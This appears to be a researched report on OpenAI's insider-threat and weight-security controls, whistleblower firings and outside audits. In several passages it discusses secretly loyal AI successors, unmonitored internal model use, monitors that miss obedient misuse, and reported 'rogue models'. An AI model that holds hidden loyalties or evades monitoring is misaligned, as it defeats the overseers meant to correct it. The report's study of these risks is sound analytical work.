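| Data centre security | Reduces physical theft | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

The measures offer the least protection against leaders because leaders control them. The people who run the fingerprint readers, vet the staff and approve outbound connections ultimately report to the chief executive.

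### How AccessManager works

In its June 2024 post on research infrastructure, OpenAI described a control that bears more directly on insiders than most of those in the newspaper's article. AccessManager is a service the company built to decide which employees can use which parts of its research systems. It works like this:

1. A researcher who needs something, such as a storage account, searches for it in AccessManager.
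2. GPT-4, one of OpenAI's own models, suggests a role, meaning a set of permissions that includes the item. The aim is to steer people towards narrow roles, since broad ones give them access to things they don't need.
3. The request goes to the approvers whom OpenAI's policy names for that item. Sensitive items, such as storage that holds model weights, require multi-party approval, so more than one authorised person has to agree. The approvers can also catch a bad suggestion from GPT-4.
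4. For sensitive items, the permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

Expiring permissions mostly protect against the misuse of stolen accounts. If a researcher needs a weight store for two weeks a year but has permanent permission, a thief who takes over the account can get in on any day. If the permission lasts only for those two weeks, a thief who takes over the account on a random day has about a 4% chance (14 ÷ 365) of being able to get in that day. The thief could still file a new request in the researcher's name, but would then have to fool the approvers.

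Multi-party approval also hinders a dishonest employee who has no good reason to open the weights. It is less effective against one who has a good reason but plans to misuse them, because the approvers see only the reason.

OpenAI did not say whether executives can override AccessManager. It wrote that policies "can be defined to be stringent or flexible", so an executive who couldn't overrule the approvers might still be able to have the policy loosened or choose different approvers. Two approvers are a weak check if both work for the person making the request. OpenAI required more than one person to approve changes to its research infrastructure code. If it treats AccessManager's policies the same way, no one could change a policy alone, but OpenAI did not say in the post whether it does.

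It also leaves open who reviews the logs. OpenAI named auditability as one of its aims, which implies that AccessManager keeps logs, but they deter an executive only if someone independent of that executive reviews them.

It is also unclear whether AccessManager governs the use of a model as well as access to its files. An employee can query a model through an internal chat page without accessing the storage that holds its weights, just as customers can when they use ChatGPT. OpenAI required multi-party approval for sensitive resources and gave that storage as an example, but did not say whether using a model through an internal chat page would also need approval.

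OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework fills in some of this. In it, OpenAI promises detailed logging for unreleased weights. It also restricts the interfaces to those weights to authorised people, and limits the rate of use and monitors it. These controls are useful, but the framework lists them as protection against unauthorised access, and an executive's access would normally be authorised. None of the framework's four risk categories (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, manipulation, and loss of control over a model) specifically concerns the company's own leaders.

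OpenAI has probably extended or replaced AccessManager since 2024. It built the tool for research systems on Microsoft's Azure, but a later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that protects model weights across "multiple cloud environments".

### Why leaders are a separate problem

Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or tell others. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. As models become more dangerous, a company will restrict who can use the best ones. The restrictions may not apply to its chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, and employees would struggle to prevent this. Once AI systems do most of the research, few people are left to see what the executive asks for. The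 executive could then have the systems train their successors to be secretly loyal to one person, and governments and armed forces might later adopt those successors without knowing about this loyalty.

Forethought does not accuse OpenAI's leaders of planning this, and it says the danger depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, especially at hacking. AI companies have already taken the first step in the argument by restricting access to their most capable models, but the last steps, such as obedient machines replacing soldiers, remain speculative. Forethought also says a leader could cite security as one reason to demand exclusive access, so a rule that OpenAI adopted against spies could give a leader a respectable reason to shut colleagues out.

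*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, bases a similar worry on commercial incentives. A company whose models can speed up its own research has a reason to keep the best ones to itself, because selling access also helps competitors. Outsiders would then have no product to test, and the company could gain economic and political power unnoticed. The report acknowledges that very little is known about how companies use their models internally, so its warning rests more on incentives than on observed cases.

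### Fewer thieves and fewer witnesses

Tenting limits the number of people who can steal a secret, but it also limits the number who might notice that something is wrong. Suppose again that each person in a tent has a 0.1% chance of leaking its secret, and that each also has an independent 2% chance of noticing and reporting serious misconduct by the project's leader. The chance of at least one report from *n* people is then 1 − 0.98^*n*:

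| People in the tent | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone reports the misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% |

Cutting the tent from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance of a leak by about eight percentage points and the chance that someone reports misconduct by more than fifty. These figures rest on assumed rates, and a leak could do more damage than the misconduct. But because a company usually finds out about leaks and may never learn of unreported misconduct, its managers will tend to make tents too small.

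In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo went further, arguing that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would increase the risk that people lose control of it and the risk that a few people gain too much power. AGI here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. Secrecy at the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept most of Congress uninformed but didn't stop spies inside the project from passing designs to the Soviet Union. This is only one case, though, and dividing the project into compartments may have limited what each spy could hand over.

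The best defense of tenting is that a stolen model escapes oversight entirely. A thief who runs the weights on other computers needs no one's approval and leaves no logs for OpenAI to read. Forethought itself calls for strong security, partly for this reason. A later essay, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, adds that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model will probably spread to competitors and eventually to models that anyone can download. Small groups could then cause political disruption with less expertise. If that is right, an executive's exclusive advantage may not last long, and keeping the weights from thieves gives everyone else time to prepare.

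The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because employees can spot misuse without knowing the secrets a thief would want. Forethought recommends telling a significant number of employees what a model can do, who is using it, for what purpose and with how much computing power. They could then notice if an executive took a tenth of the company's chips for an unexplained project, without having the weights or knowing how to train the model. The "everything or nothing" tents that one of the newspaper's sources complained about were badly suited to this, since they hid a project's existence along with its methods.

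### The firings of October 2026

A witness also has to be willing to speak. OpenAI fired three researchers on its safety team around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and co-wrote Apollo Research's report on internal deployment. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

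In a letter published on 8 October, they wrote that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak said the company had told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

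OpenAI disputes this version of events. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed the mishandling (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It told Forlini that it had found several violations by the three, but gave no specifics. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its findings.

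If Wang's account is accurate, the dispute over the email involved the kind of lingering access that expiring permissions are meant to prevent. Under AccessManager's rule for sensitive items, her access would have ended automatically unless someone renewed it. But OpenAI described that rule as applying to research infrastructure and did not mention mailboxes.

The effect on other employees could be large even if OpenAI had good grounds, because fear affects many potential witnesses at once. If each person's chance of reporting misconduct in the tent of 100 fell from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87% to 39%, about the same as if OpenAI had cut the tent to 25 people.

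The law only partly protects employees who disclose concerns. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI as saying that California generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. Bullock thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. That view is reasonable, since details of OpenAI's infrastructure would be useful to an attacker and a small non-profit may struggle to guard them. But the lack of protection for outside disclosures makes a trustworthy channel inside the company more important. An employee in a tent needs to know whom they may tell about the project outside its management.

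### Tracing leaks and logging use

OpenAI has confirmed little about how it monitors its staff. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions internal monitoring for "anomalous activity" as an early sign of insider threats. The court filing about the engineer accused of bugging a conference room describes searches made with an internal AI tool, so investigators could evidently recover at least some of an employee's searches.

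The best-known claim about leak tracing comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, security staff give the tool, a version of ChatGPT, a news article. It searches company documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information, then lists who had access to the places where it found a match. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it is unclear whether the tool has identified anyone. Such a tool would be fairly easy to build and would work best on tented projects, where few people have access. It would identify an employee who had told a reporter about misconduct as readily as one who had sold a training method.

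OpenAI has said more about monitoring its models. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public materials, argued that companies largely failed to monitor the AI they used internally, even when it wrote security-critical code. In August 2026 OpenAI was expanding automated monitoring of its internal models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This should help catch a model that disobeys, but it may miss one that faithfully carries out an executive's improper request, unless the monitor also considers who asked and why.

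That month OpenAI also wrote that it expected models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If that happens, whoever instructs the security models will have considerable power over what they flag and who receives the alerts.

### Whom to let in

Stix and colleagues propose that companies grant access to advanced internal models in tiers, according to need and possibly security clearance. A dedicated team would supervise how staff use the models, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy them. The company would also give cleared employees and government agencies a description of each model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally.

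Forethought's proposals are more technical. It wants security that holds against even the most senior executives. Helpful-only models would be available only through interfaces that log their use, or only when several people agree. Different teams would control different stages of training. The company would also compute a short digital fingerprint of each model's weights immediately after training and save copies in several safe places. If someone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. This check would not reveal a secret loyalty trained in before the fingerprint was computed, so auditors would also have to examine the training data and code.

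Giving access to a few people whose job is to look for misconduct adds little risk of a leak. In the earlier example of a tent of 20, adding three reviewers who each have a 30% chance of finding and reporting the leader's misconduct raises the chance of a report from 33% to 77%, and the chance of a leak from 2% to 2.3%. The reviewers have to be independent, because if all three rely on the same edited set of logs, they will probably miss the same things.

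OpenAI's safety staff understand the models best, but the company can fire them. Board members can dismiss a chief executive, though they depend on management for much of their information. Under the framework, OpenAI presents material changes to its board's Safety and Security Committee, but the framework does not mention the committee reading access logs or entering tents. The committee could at least require OpenAI to notify it whenever an executive asks for unmonitored use of a model.

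Outside auditors depend on OpenAI for access, though not for their jobs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of access, which Nolan reports critics thought was too little. The fired researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end METR's work with the company or to give external auditors much less access.

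## OpenAI's wider security claims and the evidence against them

Outside auditors see only what OpenAI shows them, so the public has mostly had to judge the company's security from its promises and former employees' accounts. Both OpenAI's broadest promises and the best-known evidence against them predate DeepSeek's release of R1.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*. The third was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights. The companies promised to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs required it, set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and store the weights in a suitably secure environment.

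The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The security promise covered model weights but not algorithmic secrets, which tenting mainly protects. There was no penalty for breaking that promise.

OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress that October, before an AI safety summit in Britain. It wrote that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with nobody except Microsoft, and that outside auditors had examined its security programme. It wrote only that it was "continuing to invest" in safeguards against insider threats, which repeats the July promise without describing any of them.

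OpenAI made its more ambitious promise on 21 May 2024, in the post that also announced the need-to-know rule. It wrote that it would have to improve its security "to ultimately be resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks". That is a very high standard, because an intelligence agency can spend years on one target, recruit its employees and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. By writing "ultimately", OpenAI conceded that it had not yet met this standard. The company set no date and named no test, so even a proven theft by a foreign government in 2025 would not have broken the promise. But the post does show that OpenAI was planning for attacks by foreign governments eight months before R1.

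### The intrusion of 2023

OpenAI had already lost secrets in early 2023, to a much weaker attacker if its executives identified the hacker correctly. The hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from the staff forum. Two people told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

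Executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security in the theft and did not inform the FBI.

If a private individual could steal design details from OpenAI, as the executives believed, a foreign intelligence service could probably have done so too. The FBI was also better placed than the executives to find out whether they were wrong about the hacker.

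The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, fifteen months after the staff did. In between, OpenAI published the White House commitments, the October progress report and the May update, none of which mentioned it. OpenAI had no obvious duty to mention it, but readers can't infer that nothing has gone wrong just because its security posts report no problems.

Another flaw came to light in the same week as the intrusion. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that an engineer found that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw. It exposed users' chats on their own computers, so it has little bearing on how well OpenAI guarded its models.

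### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the company's security. He thought the security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, and said most of them found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were very unhappy with him, and HR gave him an official warning.

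OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, later told the New York Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". She said the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

Accounts of the immediate cause of Aschenbrenner's firing also differ. Morris cites a report in The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner said he had shown outside researchers a document about safety and security measures after removing anything sensitive. The company reportedly objected to a line in it about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. When OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026, it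 again cited the handling of sensitive information and denied that it was punishing anyone for raising concerns.

The dispute over the firing doesn't settle whether Aschenbrenner's memo was accurate. Bourgeois accepted that Aschenbrenner had raised concerns but did not answer them. Aschenbrenner gave an overall judgement without listing flaws that an outsider could check. The forum intrusion supports what he said about algorithmic secrets, but no public evidence shows that anyone has stolen OpenAI's weights.

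The forum intrusion may not have been the incident that made him go to the board. The New York Times treats the two as the same incident, but OpenAI's staff heard about the intrusion a full year before he was fired, and Transformer puts the firing only "several months" after his warning. "Several months" may just be loose wording. Otherwise, OpenAI had a second major incident that it has not made public.

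### When Saunders saw what he described

William Saunders made the most specific charge. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that OpenAI had not made its internal security a priority. He said that during "long periods of time" while he worked there, vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

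Saunders was describing OpenAI's security before he resigned on 15 February 2024, after three years at the company. He gave that date online in *William_S's Quick takes*, and Gizmodo's *William Saunders* confirms the month. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the vulnerabilities that exposed it must have existed at some point in the eighteen months before he left. OpenAI published its description of AccessManager and the egress rule on 5 June 2024, sixteen weeks after his resignation. He could not have known first-hand how well OpenAI's controls worked by then, let alone in July 2025.

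The June post doesn't refute Saunders either. He said engineers could bypass OpenAI's access controls, so evidence that controls existed doesn't contradict him. The post's description of better controls shows what OpenAI wanted to prevent, but only testing can show whether an engineer could still get past them. OpenAI may also have introduced some of these controls while he worked there, in which case his testimony could apply to them.

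Saunders's testimony is good evidence that OpenAI protected GPT-4 poorly for some of the time before February 2024, but weak evidence about anything later. He spoke under his own name, in a setting where a deliberate lie can be a crime, and an engineer can easily know whether he was able to reach something he shouldn't. He worked on understanding and supervising models, though, not on security, so "hundreds" was probably an estimate. He also gave no dates, named no vulnerability and did not claim that anyone had exploited one.

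The number of engineers matters because OpenAI promised in July 2023 to limit access to model weights to people who needed it, though only for models more powerful than GPT-4. If the vulnerabilities lasted beyond that month, GPT-4, OpenAI's best existing model, lacked the protection the company had just promised for more powerful ones. At the 0.1% risk per person from the tenting example, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26% if 300 people could reach GPT-4's weights, and about 2% if only 20 people who needed them could.

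Saunders expected OpenAI to say that it was improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted that it would be ready in time for artificial general intelligence, which he thought could arrive in as little as three years. Unlike his account of GPT-4, this doubt also applies to the controls OpenAI adopted after he left.

### What OpenAI published between R1 and the article

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If the release led OpenAI to speed up its security work, the company's publications over the next five and a half months might show signs of it.

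OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* on 7 February, less than three weeks after R1's release and ahead of an AI summit in Paris. It wrote that it had made "significant investments" in insider threat safeguards and was putting strict access controls around its training environments and algorithmic secrets. It mentioned compartmentalization as one way to contain dangerous models but did not say which projects or people this applied to. Most of the security passage was old. OpenAI referred readers to its June 2024 post for technical detail and repeated almost word for word its security chief's remark to the New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

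In the post of 26 March, OpenAI made a change that outsiders could measure by raising the top payment in its bug bounty programme from $20,000, the maximum since at least October 2023, to $100,000. The programme rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. OpenAI also announced continuous simulated attacks by SpecterOps on its office, cloud and production systems, and said it was hiring security engineers. It wrote that physical safeguards for Stargate, its data centre building project, would develop along with its models.

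A fivefold increase in the bug bounty two months after R1 fits the claim that OpenAI had become more rigorous. However, OpenAI said it raised the bounty because it expected more numerous and persistent adversaries as it got closer to artificial general intelligence. A bug bounty also helps find holes that outsiders can exploit, which is a different problem from employees copying files.

In the OpenAI for Countries paper that spring, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight over all personnel" with access to its systems, intellectual property or models. It said nobody would get that access without its direct approval, and that it would use its own models to help with the oversight. The paper was for governments that might host OpenAI's technology, so the promise was probably meant to cover staff at foreign sites at least as much as researchers in San Francisco.

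The OpenAI statement that most resembles the Financial Times report is *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, less than three weeks before the report. In it, OpenAI listed "egress controls" among its protections for model weights, along with access control, hardened infrastructure and monitoring. The company also said it had an insider-risk programme.

OpenAI did not mention DeepSeek in any of these four documents. The table sets them against the measures that the newspaper reported.

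| Reported measure | What the four documents contain |
|---|---|
| Information tenting | Compartmentalization, as a general method (February) |
| Fingerprint checks | Nothing |
| Offline systems | Nothing |
| Blocked outbound connections | "Egress controls", with no mention of blocking by default (June) |
| Stricter staff vetting | Oversight of people with access (spring) and an insider-risk programme (June), but no vetting |
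| Data centre security | Physical safeguards for new sites (March) |
| More security staff | Recruitment of security engineers (March) |

OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was hiring security staff and working on data centre security, and it partly confirmed the egress rule. Its silence about DeepSeek is only weak evidence that R1 played no role, because a company has little to gain from announcing that a competitor's release exposed a weakness. However, the claim that R1 prompted the tightening is supported only by the newspaper's unnamed sources.

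### A deadline of OpenAI's own

OpenAI's documents suggest another reason for tightening security in the first half of 2025. On 15 April it published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its rules for dangerous models. The rules set two thresholds, High and Critical, for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

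When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires a list of security practices. Several resemble what the newspaper reported three months later:

- access according to job and need to know, with regular reviews
- divided networks and isolated workloads
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
- physical security at data centres
- regular audits by outside firms.

The list doesn't include fingerprint checks, offline storage or a rule that blocks outbound connections by default.

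In the June post, OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. In July it released the first model it treated as High. So its security staff knew from April that they would have to meet the new requirements, and by June that they would have to do so soon. This deadline would explain a burst of work in the "recent months" before the article at least as well as R1 does. Both explanations could be true, but OpenAI has published evidence only for the deadline.

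These requirements are more binding than a general promise to invest, because they take effect when a model reaches certain abilities, but they are still loose. OpenAI listed them in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, although it also wrote that it "will require" them. It did not say what kind of attacker the controls must stop, so it is unclear whether High security would stop the state attackers it had in mind in May 2024. A company could also meet the requirement to divide its network by splitting it into two large halves.

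OpenAI also handles enforcement internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The written rule for the Critical level is much stricter and requires OpenAI to stop developing a model until it has specified adequate controls. Several experts argued after the July 2026 incident that OpenAI's models seemed to have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The next month, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached it, and held back much of the work on Astra while it rebuilt its network controls. The framework therefore influenced the company's actions,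 but OpenAI itself decided when the rule applied.

### One paragraph in a system card

The first test of the High requirements came on 17 July 2025, ten days after the first coverage of the clampdown, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its user. OpenAI also published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice create a biological weapon, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

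The security section is little more than one paragraph. Most of it repeats the June post nearly word for word, and the published text includes a copying error, "As we have As we have previously described". OpenAI again listed access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls, monitoring and its insider-risk programme. Elsewhere in the card, it mentioned extra controls against the theft of a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals.

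This paragraph gives readers very little information. OpenAI said it had activated "the associated safeguards", which may or may not include security, but did not say it had met the High security standard. It described no attempt to steal the weights and named no auditor. In April it had written that it would summarise security findings and key figures from its audits for the public, but the paragraph contains neither. It may have intended to publish them elsewhere.

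OpenAI was much more precise about attempts to misuse the model through its normal interface. Sixteen biology specialists and experienced testers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal limits for biological risk. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of question, and OpenAI fixed them. Some secrecy about network defences is reasonable, but OpenAI could have reported how many times testers tried to reach the model's weights, and how often they succeeded, without revealing their methods.

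The imbalance matters because someone who stole the model could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without OpenAI's monitoring, which would defeat most of the safeguards OpenAI did measure. Yet when OpenAI explained why it found the remaining risks acceptable, it discussed only ways users might get harmful information out of the product.

OpenAI could also easily have used the card to confirm or correct the Financial Times article, but it reused its June text. The article therefore had no visible effect on what OpenAI was willing to disclose.

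### What the law made OpenAI write down

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework has more legal force. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a materially false statement about compliance can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, but a public finding that it had misled the state would be embarrassing.

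The security chapter confirms more of the newspaper's list than any earlier document. Besides the staff screening and restricted egress mentioned earlier, OpenAI listed access controls and inspections at the sites that host its models, and encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit. The chapter does not mention fingerprint readers, tents or offline computers. The document dates from 2026, so it can't show which of these controls existed in July 2025.

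Some of OpenAI's commitments are so loosely worded that they would be hard to break. It promised "appropriate" measures and wrote that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access to unreleased models. Its specific protections for weights cover only unreleased models, though a thief would also want the weights of released ones. The chapter's examples of critical assets include weights, training data and customer data, but not algorithmic secrets, which are the closest match to what the hacker took in 2023.

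Future versions of the framework may be more informative, because OpenAI must reassess it at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. If OpenAI drops the egress rule or multi-party approval, outsiders should be able to tell by comparing versions.

### What outside assessors could inspect

Several outsiders have graded OpenAI, and it has scored well by the industry's standards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, against an average of 53%.

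The companies did far worse on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI scored 66.7%, or two of the three points available. It did not earn the third, which was for an insider threat detection programme, though its promise had included one. Only Anthropic earned that point.

These scores measure disclosure, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks and press reports. OpenAI therefore lost no points for Saunders's testimony or the forum intrusion, and would have earned none for a programme it had not described publicly. It was already advertising for an insider risk investigator in early 2024, so it probably had at least the beginnings of a programme. It publicly named the programme in June 2025, which might have earned the missing point without any change in its security.

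The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes a broader comparison of AI companies. OpenAI scored 2.28 out of a possible 4.3 in the summer 2026 edition, second to Anthropic's 2.66, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ for its safety frameworks and a B- for sharing information, but did not grade information security separately. Fortune (2025) reported that reviewers for the previous winter's edition used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies; they did not inspect any company's network.

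OpenAI has said since 2023 that it undergoes SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an accounting firm tests samples of evidence to see whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. It has since added certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. Both are useful checks on routine matters, such as whether former employees' accounts get closed. But an audited company largely decides which systems the auditors examine, and OpenAI has not made clear whether they examined its research clusters or only the products that business customers buy. OpenAI (2023) wrote that customers could read the audit reports through an online portal, so the general public mostly can't.

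The timing of the audits is another reason for caution. OpenAI already had them in October 2023. That same year, a hacker read its staff forum and, if Saunders is right, hundreds of engineers may have been able to steal GPT-4. Either the auditors did not examine the systems involved, or the controls they tested worked while others failed.

Simulated attacks would be the best evidence, because the testers try to do what a thief would. OpenAI hired a consultancy for this before June 2024 and SpecterOps by March 2025, but it has not published how far either got.

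Two members of Congress pressed OpenAI for more information after the July 2026 incident, though a letter from an individual member does not oblige a company to hand anything over. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested, and wrote that its answers revealed "flawed cybersecurity practices". A week later, Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.
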